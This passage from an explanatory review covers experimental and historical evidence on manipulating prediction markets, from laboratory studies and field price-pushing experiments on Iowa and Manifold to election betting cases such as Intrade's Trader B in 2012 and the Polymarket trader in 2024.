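
The effect of manipulation looks less dramatic in Brier scores. If we treat each period's average price as a probability, the published figures imply scores of about 0.26 for the ordinary market, 0.24 for the market with extra cash, and 0.28 for the periods with an active manipulator. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and someone who saw all the clues would have scored about 0.1. The prices were bad forecasts even without manipulators, mainly because they were too high. Shares that turned out to be worthless traded at about 61 on average, and shares that turned out to be worth 100 traded at about 71. Forecasters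 could still learn something from whether the price was higher or lower than usual, but the manipulators removed that difference.

The experiment also had only one session per condition, so it compares just three groups of eight traders. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) similarly criticizes laboratory studies in general for rarely including more than a handful of markets, and for using markets quite unlike real ones.

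In the four periods of the manipulation session when no manipulator was active, prices averaged 56, 63, 56 and 61, while the clues justified prices of about 94, 80, 6 and 98. Traders may have been cautious because they suspected a manipulator, or this group may have been bad at sharing information. The same four sets of clues, with the outcomes swapped, had also produced poor prices in the ordinary market, so four periods are far too few to tell which explanation is right.

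### Whether the open orders stayed informative

Deck and colleagues found one hopeful sign in the bids and asks that nobody had accepted yet. The manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but posted only 22% of the bids and asks. In about half of the periods, they mainly accepted other people's offers, which is the quickest way to produce a new price. In one period, the manipulator took part in 82% of the trades but posted 12% of the bids and none of the asks.

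The ordinary traders, who had clues about the true value, therefore posted most of the open orders. Traders with favourable clues are more likely to post bids, and those with unfavourable clues are more likely to post asks. Deck and colleagues subtracted the number of open asks from the number of open bids and found that this measure still differed between good and worthless shares when a manipulator was active (p = 0.043), while the average price did not. The five forecasters who earned the most in that session responded to the open orders and largely ignored the price, while the five who earned the least followed the price.

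An apparent labelling error in the 2011 working paper makes the evidence less reliable than it looks. Deck and colleagues write that they swapped the two outcomes for the manipulation session so that returning participants couldn't rely on memory, but their comparison of open orders seems to use the unswapped outcomes. The paper gives average volumes of 26.25 trades for worthless shares and 24.88 for shares worth 100, which match the period-by-period figures only if the two columns are switched.

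If the columns are the wrong way round, asks outnumbered bids by *more* when the share was worth 100, so the open orders pointed in the wrong direction. The sign of the first-time forecasters' −0.51 may be wrong for the same reason. The main result holds either way, because a correlation of about zero stays about zero when the outcomes are swapped. The earnings comparison also favours the open orders either way, if the researchers calculated earnings from the correct outcomes. Deck and colleagues still describe bids and asks as informative in the abstract of the 2013 journal version.

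Even if they are right, the protection might not last. Deck and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a manipulator who knew forecasters were reading the order book could fill it with misleading offers. The manipulators in the earlier observer experiment distorted their bids and asks, and misleading people this way may be cheaper than trading.

### Manipulators who made money

Manipulators made money overall in three of the five experiments, although the usual argument for the resilience of markets is that each attempt to move the price costs the manipulator money.

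Veiga and Vorsatz used a robot as the manipulator in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (2008, published in a journal in 2010). The 432 students traded in 36 sessions, twelve per session. The asset was worth 125, 375 or 525. Each student started a round with four shares and could not sell shares they did not own. In some sessions, four traders knew the exact value and the other eight knew nothing. In the others, six or all twelve traders knew one value that the asset did not have.

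The robot had no information about the value. It waited 25 seconds, bought ten shares by repeatedly outbidding the best offer, and then sold them along with four shares of its own. The students knew that an uninformed computer was trading, but they did not know its strategy.

The robot never significantly changed the last price of a round. It raised the average price in one situation, from 234 to 303, when the asset was worth only 125 and some traders knew its exact value (p = 0.046). With nine comparisons, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one such result by luck. But an earlier experiment by the same researchers also found that a robot could raise the price of a low-value asset when insiders knew its exact value. That market had fewer shares and fewer insiders, and even the final prices were higher with the robot.

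In the earlier experiment, Veiga and Vorsatz attributed the increase to uninformed traders who took the robot's early purchases as a sign that somebody knew the asset was valuable. These traders raised their bids, and the robot could then sell to them. This works only if the purchases could plausibly have come from an insider, which may be why the average price did not rise in sessions where nobody knew the exact value.

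A trader who did nothing would have earned 1,367 units per round on average. The robot earned between 1,391 and 1,502, depending on what the other traders knew, while the uninformed humans who traded alongside it earned about 1,230. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the robot lost money by influencing the market.

Some traders with partial information earned much less when the robot was present. When each of the twelve traders knew one value the asset did not have, those who had ruled out 375 had to decide between 125 and 525, and early buying suggested 525. In rounds where the asset was worth 125, they earned 339 units without the robot and 5 with it.

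In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, the manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, although nobody paid them to. The ordinary traders lost 9% of their cash on average. The manipulators knew what the share was worth, so they could profit from trading with people who didn't, as long as they kept the price from revealing it.

Both results weaken the first condition for self-correction, that the stake grows with the distortion. A manipulator who sells the overpriced contracts before settlement may escape the loss, and one with inside information can profit from some trades while using others to mislead people.

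### What suspicion costs

An accurate price helps decision-makers only if they rely on it. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) tested whether decision-makers use a price when they think someone may have manipulated it.

Each of their 14 sessions had eight traders and four managers. Traders could buy and sell a contract for each of three possible states of the world, and the contract for the true state paid 10 units. As in the 2006 experiment, half of the traders knew that one of the two false states was false, and the other half knew that the second one was. After two minutes of trading, the managers saw all the transaction prices, but not the open bids and asks, and voted for a policy. A policy that matched the true state paid each manager 400 units, and one that didn't match cost each of them 400. Keeping the status quo paid each manager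 100 whatever the state. Following the market therefore paid more on average than keeping the status quo if the market was right more than 62.5% of the time.

In about half of the periods, two traders became manipulators. They knew that a particular state was false, and each earned 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for that state. In seven sessions, everyone knew at the start of each period whether manipulators were active. In the other seven, the managers and other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were active. The table shows how often the true state had the highest closing price and how the managers used the prices.

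| Market | Price is right | Votes that follow the price | Average payoff from actual votes | Average payoff from always following the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knows it | 93% | 89% | 312 | 343 |
| No manipulators, but people suspect them | 95% | 76% | 237 | 374 |
| Manipulators, and everyone knows it | 75% | 59% | 78 | about 200 |
| Manipulators, and people suspect them | 68% | 58% | 78 | about 140 |

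When manipulation was suspected, prices were more volatile but pointed to the true state as often as before. The managers still trusted them less, and earned 237 units when they could have earned 374. Most of the lost votes went to the status quo, whose share rose from 2% to 13% (p = 0.045). Nobody had manipulated the market in these periods, so the whole loss came from mistrust.

When manipulators were active and everybody knew it, the average payoff fell from 312 to 78. Worse prices explain about 140 units of that fall, since always following the market would now have earned about 200 instead of 343. Managers lost the other 90 or so units by making less use of the prices they had. If they had ignored the market completely, they would have earned 100 instead of 78.

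Excessive caution cannot explain this, because a cautious manager would choose the status quo. Instead, 30% of the votes went to a policy that the market did not favour, up from 8% when everyone knew there were no manipulators. The managers seem to have tried to outguess the manipulators, and they were bad at it. They could have looked at how far apart the prices were. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it indicated the right policy in 25 of 28 manipulated markets.

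The manipulators earned more than twice the 250 units they could have expected from not trading and letting the managers choose correctly. They averaged 605 units when everyone knew about them and 667 when people only suspected them.

In five of the fourteen sessions, managers would have done better with the status quo than by trusting the market during the manipulated periods. Choo and colleagues observe that managers followed the price most often in the sessions where it was most reliable. Managers may therefore have had some ability to tell good markets from bad ones, but fourteen sessions are too few to test this properly.

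A manipulator who wants to stop people from using a forecast may therefore not need to move the price. Making people believe that someone has moved it might be enough, and a well-publicized failed attack could do that.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ most obviously in how much the manipulators cared about their trading results. In the observer experiment, a trader's cash and tickets were worth about 300 units on average, and a manipulator could earn at most 200 by misleading observers. Choo and colleagues offered 1,000 units for misleading managers, when a trader's starting cash and contracts were worth 250. Deck and colleagues didn't count trading results toward manipulators' pay at all. The harm increases in the same order. Manipulators did little or no harm to observers who could see every order. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, prices were right 68% to 75%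 of the time instead of 93% to 95%, and in Deck and colleagues' experiment, the price conveyed no information.

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* provides some separate evidence that financial risk deters manipulation. In a conditional decision market, traders predict the result of each option under consideration, and the exchange cancels all bets on options that are not chosen. A trader can therefore bet against an option without losing money if doing so ensures that nobody picks it. In an online experiment, people manipulated such markets when they traded alone and could control the decision, but stopped once a second trader made manipulation risky.

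The manipulators' budgets explain less than they seem to. Deck and colleagues emphasise that their manipulators were well funded, but they had only a third of the market's money. In the observer experiment, manipulators were half of the traders and started with half of the cash and tickets. The difference was in who controlled the money. When four manipulators share a goal, each prefers to let the other three pay for it, a problem that Deck and colleagues point out in both of the earlier designs. Their own design gave a third of the money to a single manipulator, who had nobody else to rely on.

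The direction of the manipulation also matters. In the 2006 experiment, everyone knew that the manipulators wanted a high price, and the other traders more than cancelled the bias. In the observer experiment, the target was unrelated to the truth, so manipulators pushed towards the right answer half the time. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, manipulators always wanted forecasters to choose the wrong outcome, so their efforts could not cancel out across periods. Other traders also could not tell which way the manipulators were pushing without already knowing the answer.

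Choo and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of traders' knowledge about manipulators. Their traders sometimes knew that manipulators were active, but never which state the manipulators favoured. Knowing that manipulators were active helped only slightly, raising the share of markets with the right price from 68% to 75%. Traders in the 2006 experiment could probably correct the price because they knew the direction of the manipulation, but none of the five experiments varied that knowledge while keeping the manipulators' pay and budgets the same.

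## Field experiments in which researchers push real market prices

In a field experiment, unlike a laboratory one, researchers trade in an existing market against people who have their own opinions about an election or a horse race. The researchers know that their own trades carry no information about the event, whereas nobody can be certain of this in past cases of suspected manipulation. They can also compare the price they pushed with similar prices they left alone.

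The effect of pushing prices lasted for very different lengths of time in three field experiments. It was gone within about 20 minutes at racetracks and within about a day in a market on the 2000 US presidential election. On the website Manifold, more than half of the effect remained after 60 days.

### Bets that disappear before the race

In the 1990s the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at horse-racing tracks and cancelled them before the race. Racetracks use parimutuel betting, in which the track pools all the bets, takes a cut, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. If 10% of the money is on a horse, its implied chance of winning is therefore about 10%.

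Suppose a betting pool holds $20,000, of which $2,000 is on one horse. If a researcher bets $1,000 on that horse, its share of the pool rises from 10% to 14.3%. Some bettors may think the person who placed the bet knows something they don't, and back the horse too. Others may decide that the horse now pays too little for its chances and back a different one. When the researcher cancels the bet, the horse's share will return to about 10% unless one of these reactions outweighed the other.

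In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) bet $500 or $1,000 on each chosen horse and compared it with another that had similar odds before the bet. The bets visibly moved the odds. They seemed to draw a little extra money to the chosen horse, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

Camerer's interpretation changed between drafts. The working paper, *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?* (1996), concluded that bettors did not mistake the bets for information. By 1998 he thought that some bettors had made that mistake and others hadn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. If so, the result depends on the mix of bettors at the track, and a crowd with more imitators might have been easier to fool.

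The quick return of the odds is weak evidence that other bettors correct a false price, because Camerer withdrew his bets after about 12 minutes. Nobody had to bet against him to bring the odds back. In a prediction market, a trade keeps affecting the price until somebody trades the other way.

Bettors also had good reason to ignore an early bet. About half the money in Camerer's races arrived in the last three minutes. Rhode and Strumpf point out that a racetrack insider should bet at the last moment, because an early bet attracts attention and any money that follows it reduces the payout. In a prediction market, a trader with news locks in the price by buying immediately, so an early trade is more believable.

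### Eleven trades in the Iowa markets

Rhode and Strumpf left their money in the market. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of them made eleven planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, where nobody could invest more than $500. For the election, the exchange offered a winner-take-all contract, which paid out if the candidate won the most votes nationwide, and a vote-share contract, which paid according to the candidate's share of the vote.

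Rhode and Strumpf made the trades about ten days apart and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party each one favoured. Four trades were in the winner-take-all market alone, three in the vote-share market alone, and four in both. The researchers chose to trade late in the evening, when few people were watching and it was harder to check for news. They traded $3,116 in total, about 2% of the exchange's volume on the election. A typical trade was $240 in the winner-take-all market (28% of an average day's volume) and $120 in the vote-share market (181%).

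Half an hour after a trade, the winner-take-all price had moved by 2.5 cents on average. Across all eleven trades, the price moved by about 4% of its starting value. Half of that change had reversed within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

Rhode and Strumpf also used the two kinds of contract to test whether other traders mistook their trades for news. Real news about a candidate should move both prices, since both depend on the same votes. When they pushed the price in only one market, the price in the other barely moved, so traders apparently did not take the trades for news.

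When Rhode and Strumpf pushed both markets, the effect was smaller than when they pushed one, at about 2%, but it lasted about a day. They think these trades were more convincing because a real insider would have used both markets. Pushing both also meant that nobody could check the pushed price against an independent estimate of the same election in the other market. The confidence intervals are wide, so the difference could be due to chance.

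Prices also recovered more slowly later in the campaign, although the market was larger by then. The later pushes moved prices by 8%, and about half of that change remained after five hours. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that the newer traders may have been less experienced, and mention a mistake that many traders made on election night without any manipulation. When the television networks projected that George W. Bush would win the Electoral College, his winner-take-all contract rose to nearly a dollar, even though it paid on the popular vote, which he was about to lose. Traders did not correct the price until the next day.

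Eleven trades are too few to detect a small, lasting effect. The winner-take-all price moved within a range of 3.8 cents on a typical day, which for a random walk implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 cents per day. Averaged over the eight pushes in that market, the margin of error would be roughly 1.2 cents after twelve hours and 4.4 cents after a week. The original push was 2.5 cents, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that much of the push disappeared within half a day, but a remaining effect of one cent could have lasted for weeks undetected.

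### Random pushes in 817 markets

The economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi solved this problem by pushing prices in hundreds of markets. They ran the experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, on Manifold, where users write the questions and usually settle them too. In August 2024 Manifold had well over 2,000 open markets, compared with 504 on Polymarket and 312 on Kalshi.

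Traders on Manifold used a play currency called Mana. During the experiment they could convert 100 Mana into a $1 donation to charity but could not cash it out. Many also cared about their place in the site's rankings. Manifold's prices were about as accurate as those on more traditional exchanges, so the traders were evidently making an effort.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first group they bought Yes contracts until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in the second they bought No contracts until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. They left out markets that had fewer than ten traders, were less than a week old, or would have cost more than 200 Mana ($2) to move. They recorded the price every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

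The main measure was the gap between the average prices in the Yes and No groups, adjusted for small differences before the push. The gap started at 10 points.

| Time since the push | Gap in points | 95% confidence interval | Share of the push remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 100% |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 | 56% |

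Some markets had settled by day 60, so their final prices did not depend on the push. In the 771 markets still open, 59% of the push remained.

This surprised Rasooly and Rozzi, who wrote in their preregistered plan that they expected a gap of about 3 points after a week. Other traders did push prices back, but most of the first month's correction came in the first week.

Some markets recovered faster than others. The next table shows how much of the push traders had undone after a week.

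| Feature of the market | Undone in markets with more of it | Undone in markets with less of it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

All five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Popular questions tend to have many traders, many comments and a Metaculus page, so the experiment cannot show which of these features helps. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 each, only 37% of the push was gone after a week.

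### Why traders leave a false price alone

Rasooly and Rozzi built a model with two reasons why a push to the price might last. One is that traders dislike risk and have limited money. In their basic simulation, eleven traders have 100 units of money each, and their estimates of an event's probability are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%. The price settles at 50%. An outsider then buys contracts until the price reaches 55%, and keeps them. The other traders sell, but selling requires each of them to take on more risk, and the price falls only to about 53% on average. With 61 traders instead of eleven, it falls almost to 51%.

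The other reason is that traders learn from the price. The model describes this with a simple formula:

new estimate = λ × market price + (1 − λ) × own estimate

Here λ is the weight a trader gives to the price (different from the λ in the Kyle market). A trader who thought the chance was 40% and gives the price half the weight will move to 47.5% after seeing a price of 55%. The trader still thinks the price is too high, but has less reason to bet against it. In the simulation, traders undo 40% of the push if they ignore the price, 16% if λ is 0.8, and none if they adopt the price as their own estimate.

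Traders are often sensible to learn from the price, because Manifold's prices are usually accurate and a sudden jump may reflect real news. A Metaculus forecast on the same question gives them something else to rely on, which may be why markets with one recovered faster.

Rasooly and Rozzi suspect their pushes lasted partly because they were small. A price that moves from 40% to 45% still looks plausible, while a jump to 95% would probably look like a mistake. They also think they may have understated the danger of manipulation, since a real manipulator could make repeated bets of different sizes in the same market.

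The experiment doesn't show that traders learned from the false prices. In the basic simulation, 60% of the push remains even without any learning. The Metaculus comparison comes closest to direct evidence, but only about 76 of the 817 markets had a matching question on Metaculus, and the p-value is 0.096.

Inattention is a simpler explanation. When Rasooly and Rozzi planned a follow-up, they found that only 104 of the 556 markets they had pushed had seen any trading in the previous 24 hours. In the others, quite possibly nobody who looked at the price in the following days cared enough to trade.

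Traders had little financial reason to correct the price. Manifold's automated market maker keeps a reserve of Yes and No contracts and sets the price from the ratio between them. With 1,000 of each, as in the simulation, moving the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 Mana. If the true chance is 50%, a trader who moves it back has to stake about 96 Mana for an expected gain of 5 Mana, worth five cents as a donation to charity. Even if the push cost the full 200 Mana, the expected gain from reversing it would be only about ten cents. These markets therefore barely met the second condition for self-correction, that the reward be large enough to justify doing the research and tying up money.

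Automated programs do a large share of the trading on Manifold, and they could collect such small gains with little effort. But a program would have needed another estimate of the probability to detect that a price of 55% was wrong.

### The follow-up with real money

In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could redeem for dollars at about one to one, minus a 5% fee. These markets used the same website and pricing rule, so Rasooly and Rozzi could test whether play money had been the problem.

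Between December 2024 and February 2025, the researchers pushed prices in 110 of the new markets, roughly half up and half down. They moved prices by 4 points instead of 5 because their first results were already circulating and they worried that a series of identical 5-point bets would look suspicious. The average push cost $15.72, and the most expensive cost $175.

The gap between the two groups started at 8 points. It fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so traders had undone about 42% of the push. The 95% confidence interval for the six-day gap is wide, from 1.8 to 7.5 points. Manifold then abruptly closed the Sweepcash markets, which ended data collection a day early for some of the sample.

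Trading activity seems to have mattered more than whether the markets used real money. After a week, traders had undone only 25% of the push in the play-money markets overall, but 51% in those with some trading on the previous day. The Sweepcash markets were busier than the play-money markets, which may explain why their traders undid more. With only 110 markets, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of real money.

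The reward for correcting a price was also small. For a typical push in a market near 50%, a trader would have had to stake about $14.50 to gain an average of 60 cents. Sixty cents is much more than five cents, but most people wouldn't research a question for it.

### Reconciling the three experiments

Camerer's result conflicts with the others less than it seems, because he removed his own bets. The two prediction-market experiments are harder to reconcile. Rhode and Strumpf could have missed a small effect that lasted for weeks because their experiment had low statistical power, but that can't explain why half of their average push disappeared within two hours. On Manifold, even the busier markets took about a week to undo half of a push.

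The most likely explanation is that the Iowa traders paid more attention and had better outside information. About a thousand people were active in a market on a single presidential election, and they had constant polls and news coverage and usually a second price to compare. Manifold markets had 27 traders on average, and the question might be about a YouTube streamer or a video game. Few people knew enough about such topics to be confident that the probability was 40% rather than 45%.

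Disagreement among traders may also have slowed the correction. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racetrack bettors broadly agree on what a horse's odds should be because races are frequent. In their simulation, traders undo 52% of the push if they all start with the same estimate, and 40% if their estimates are evenly spread.

Busier markets recovered faster in the main Manifold experiment, but Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests one reason the largest exchanges may not be the safest. Moving a price by 4 points in a very large market costs a lot, so undoing the move also costs a lot, and traders who dislike risk may stop sooner. Traders may also be more likely to think an expensive trade came from somebody with information. On the other hand, large markets have more traders to share the risk and offer a bigger reward for research. The evidence doesn't settle which effect is stronger, because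 researchers in these experiments only pushed markets where moving the price took a few hundred dollars or less.

### What the researchers did not measure

None of the three experiments directly measured the damage to accuracy. If prices are right on average, a random 5-point push adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the Brier score. After 60 days each price on Manifold was still off by about 2.8 points, which adds about 0.0008. These increases are so small that detecting even the larger one reliably would take roughly 3,000 settled markets. By July 2024, only 127 of the markets in the main experiment had settled.

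The damage grows with the square of the push, so a 20-point push would add 0.04 if it lasted. Rasooly and Rozzi used only one size of push in each experiment, so their results don't show how much of a 20-point push would last.

The researchers also didn't measure whether people outside the market saw the false prices and acted on them.

Finally, the experiments could not test whether the prospect of manipulation attracts informed traders beforehand, as Hanson and Oprea's theory requires. The researchers traded in secret, and other traders had no particular reason to expect them. To test the theory, researchers would have to tell traders in some randomly chosen markets, well in advance, that somebody was going to try to move the price. They could then check whether those markets attracted a larger number of informed traders and produced more accurate prices than markets without a manipulator.

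## Suspected attacks on election markets from 1880 to 2026

In past cases of suspected manipulation, observers usually see only a large trade and a price change. The trader may want to move the price, may think the market is wrong, or may know something others don't. Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the trade.

Some suspected manipulation may have been trading on inside knowledge, which could easily look the same to someone who saw only the trades. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* reports that 52% of longshot bets in Polymarket's military and defence markets won. Longshot bets should mostly lose if prices are right, so some of these bettors probably knew what was about to happen.

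Researchers can't observe what the price would have been without the suspected manipulation, so they compare the actual price with a substitute, such as the price an hour earlier or the price of a similar contract on another exchange. An earlier price is a good substitute only if no real news arrived in the meantime.

### Election betting on Wall Street

Before scientific opinion polls existed, New Yorkers bet openly on elections, and newspapers printed the odds almost daily in the weeks before a vote. Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 of these quotations from 52 presidential, state and city elections between 1880 and 1944. In 1916, people bet the equivalent of $158 million in year-2000 dollars, more than twice what the election campaigns spent.

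Party officials bet in public, and Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation in New York City, reputedly kept a betting fund. Their opponents often complained that these bets were propaganda. In 1916 Democrats claimed that money was flowing to Wall Street to make Woodrow Wilson look like a loser, because farmers in upstate New York paid attention to the odds.

Rhode and Strumpf found 46 newspaper charges of this kind. In 19 of them, someone had allegedly bet real money to move the odds, 11 times for the Democrat and 8 times for the Republican. The other 27 involved either fake bets between friends or bluffs, in which someone offered a bet at inflated odds and withdrew it when anyone accepted. Bluffs cost no money, but they apparently didn't work. On days with an alleged bluff or fake bet for the Democrat, the Democrat's price was slightly lower than usual.

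Prices changed more during the alleged attacks with real money. The table shows how many percentage points the Democrat's price was from its usual level in the same race.

| Alleged attack | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 5 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the Democrat, presidential races | +5.9 | +10.5 | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| For the Democrat, all races | +1.0 | +4.4 | +5.4 | +4.6 |
| For the Republican, presidential races | −3.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 |
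| For the Republican, all races | −2.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −2.1 |

Rhode and Strumpf concluded that prices returned to near their earlier level within days. That fairly describes the presidential races, where prices had also been volatile before the alleged Democratic attacks. It doesn't fit the second row, where most of the increase remained after five days. Rhode and Strumpf acknowledge this exception and suggest that manipulation had longer-lasting effects in local races.

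Half of the alleged attacks with real money came within four days of the election, so a price that took five days to recover could have misled people until they voted.

These figures are based on 19 accusations, and nobody knows how many were true. Newspapers were more likely to report an accusation when the odds had just moved sharply, and some of those moves may have been responses to real news. The data also leave out any attack that nobody noticed.

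The betting odds were good forecasts despite the partisan money. The favourite won almost every presidential election, and about four-fifths of all quoted odds, excluding even odds, favoured the eventual winner. The main error was that favourites won more often than their prices implied. Partisans probably didn't cause this, since they were mostly accused of making a favourite look even stronger, which would have produced the opposite error.

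The exception among presidential elections was 1916, when Charles Hughes was the narrow favourite and Wilson won. Hughes's defeat depended on an unexpected loss in California, so it is weak evidence that the Republican money Democrats had complained about distorted the odds. Across all the races, candidates priced slightly above 50% won less often than those priced slightly below it, but the difference is not statistically significant. If it is real, it might mean that parties paid to turn narrow underdogs into narrow favourites.

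### Berlin in 1999 and TradeSports in 2004

There is some documentary evidence for the suspected manipulation of two online markets on Berlin's 1999 state election. A subscriber to a mailing list for members of the FDP, a small liberal party, forwarded an email from the list to the team running one of the markets. Trading in FDP contracts increased after the email went out, but trading in every other party's contracts did too, so the increase alone is weak evidence of manipulation. Economists who examined the two markets reported evidence of manipulation, and later researchers cite the case as an attempt that briefly succeeded.

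Rhode and Strumpf studied two attacks on the Bush contract on TradeSports in 2004. In the first, on September 13, sales worth about $40,000 lowered the price by 13 points in 14 minutes. The second was the collapse on October 15. Both price drops were about ten times larger than any other change in six weeks of trading records, and trading during them was roughly a hundred times heavier than normal. The price had barely moved in the hour before each drop, so neither looks like part of a trend.

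The September attack used more money, moved the price less, and lasted longer. Its effect remained statistically detectable for about 45 minutes after the selling stopped, compared with three minutes in October. If the trader had immediately bought the contracts back at the displayed prices, the September attack would have made a profit of about 4%. Rhode and Strumpf doubt that this was possible, because buying that many contracts would have pushed the price up again.

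One explanation is that a 13-point fall could have been a response to news, while a 44-point fall in three minutes was obviously strange. Rasooly and Rozzi suggested something similar about their small pushes on Manifold. Two episodes can't establish the pattern, but a small price distortion may be more believable than a large one.

Rhode and Strumpf noticed that prices seemed to recover faster over time, from days on Wall Street to hours in Iowa and minutes on TradeSports. Part of this trend may come from the records, because the Wall Street odds were recorded daily at best, and a distortion that lasted 20 minutes in 1904 would have left no trace. The next large case also did not fit the trend.

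### The trader who backed Romney in 2012

The exchange Intrade attracted more than $230 million in bets during the 2012 presidential campaign. It gave researchers a record of every trade, with account holders identified by number instead of name. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) used these records to follow 6,300 accounts over two years.

One account, known as Trader B, bet only on Mitt Romney, either by buying Romney contracts or by selling Barack Obama contracts. It supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney during the campaign, and a third in the last two weeks. When Obama won, the trader lost $6,882,186, by far the largest loss on the exchange.

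Unlike the TradeSports attacker, who pushed the price, Trader B made almost three-quarters of the account's trades through standing orders that waited for someone else to accept them. A large enough standing order can hold a price in place. Suppose there are bids for 40,000 Romney contracts at 30 cents, and then news makes the contract worth 20 cents. Informed traders will sell, but every sale takes place at 30 cents until the bids run out.

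Something very similar happened on Election Day. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, observers noticed bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30, roughly ten times the number on offer. There were also offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. On Betfair, a British exchange with nearly identical contracts, prices were moving towards Obama as information came in. Intrade's prices hardly moved for hours, despite heavy trading.

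This is an odd way to make money, because someone who leaves large standing orders on election night will trade mostly with people who have fresher news. Rothschild and Sethi later matched the completed trades to Trader B, who spent over $375,000 in the 90 minutes after 7:30 p.m. The orders disappeared at about 9 p.m., almost exactly when voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls. Obama's price then quickly rose to its level on Betfair.

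The sudden jump is the best evidence that Trader B had been holding the price down. Other traders had a strong incentive to correct the price, but they lacked the capital and time to do so. At 7:30 p.m. they would have needed more than $100,000 to buy the Obama contracts on offer at about 70, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade quickly. Exploiting the price gap between Intrade and Betfair was also awkward, because it required separate deposits on each exchange, and Betfair's were in pounds.

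Rothschild and Sethi considered three motives.

- **A sincere belief in Romney.** Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair, so a sincere bettor should have bought them there. Betfair was hard to use from the United States, however, and Rothschild and Sethi could not rule this motive out.
- **Insurance for other investments.** In 2004, share prices had risen and fallen with Bush's chances, so a Romney bet might have protected someone who would lose money if shares rose after a Romney win. But when Obama's price fell from 71 to about 65 around the first debate in 2012, share prices fell slightly too. A bet on Romney would have been poor insurance against a rise in the market.
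- **Politics.** A candidate who seems to have a chance may find it easier to raise money, keep volunteers and get supporters to vote. Total spending on the 2012 presidential race was over $2.6 billion, which makes $6.9 million look fairly cheap.

They thought the political motive was the most plausible, and the timing of the withdrawal supports it, because a price that might encourage Romney's voters lost most of its usefulness once the swing states had finished voting.

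Rothschild and Sethi call the attempt "modestly successful" because it seems to have kept the price slightly wrong for several days and more seriously wrong for a few hours. They doubt it achieved any political purpose. People posted pictures of the strange order book online that afternoon, and anyone could compare Intrade's prices with Betfair's.

Intrade still forecast the election well and was about as well calibrated as sophisticated poll aggregators. For the last few months, Obama's price on Intrade was 5 to 10 points lower than on Betfair. If Obama's Intrade price was 70%, Intrade's Brier score for the winner was 0.09, and Betfair's would have been between 0.04 and 0.06. Intrade was therefore somewhat less accurate on this one question, but nobody knows how much of the gap Trader B caused.

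Much of the resistance to Trader B must have come from people who were already committed to Obama, rather than from neutral researchers looking for mistakes. On Intrade, 87% of traders never switched from one candidate to the other, and relatively unbiased traders accounted for only 15% of trading. The most successful of these Obama supporters risked $2.1 million and made $867,059. Trader B gave other traders the kind of chance to profit that Hanson and Oprea's theory relies on, but we can't tell from the trading records whether anyone did more research because of it.

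### The French trader on Polymarket in 2024

In 2024 Polymarket identified a French national as the source of about $45 million in bets on Donald Trump. The bets raised Trump's price, at least temporarily, and at one point he led Kamala Harris by 32 points on the exchange while polls showed her narrowly ahead. The gap made people suspicious, although a candidate with a 66% chance of winning may expect to win by a very small margin.

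Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, told DL News that either a wealthy trader was moving the price irrationally or a well-informed one was moving it for good reason. In The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* (2024), analysts at Presto said Polymarket's statement that it had found no evidence of manipulation supported the view that its prices reflected the available information. In the same article, analysts at Kaiko, a market-data company, said the market lacked liquidity and pointed to one bettor whose order had filled at much worse prices than those displayed. A patient trader would try to avoid that, whether trading on good information or manipulating the price.

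The bets paid off when Trump won, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because someone who bought Trump contracts purely as propaganda would have made the same profit. Trader B's case shows how much the judgment of a trader can depend on the result. Trader B traded about 2.06 million contracts, each paying $10 if it won, and held nearly all of them to the end. If Romney had won, Trader B would have made nearly $14 million and might now be remembered as an unusually good judge of elections.

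We can't learn much about the effect on accuracy from the result either. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump's price a week before the election was 66.7%, for a Brier score of 0.11. If the price would have been 55% without the French trader's purchases, they improved the score from 0.20 to 0.11, whether he was a manipulator, a fan or an expert. If Harris had won, the same purchases would have worsened the score from 0.30 to 0.44.

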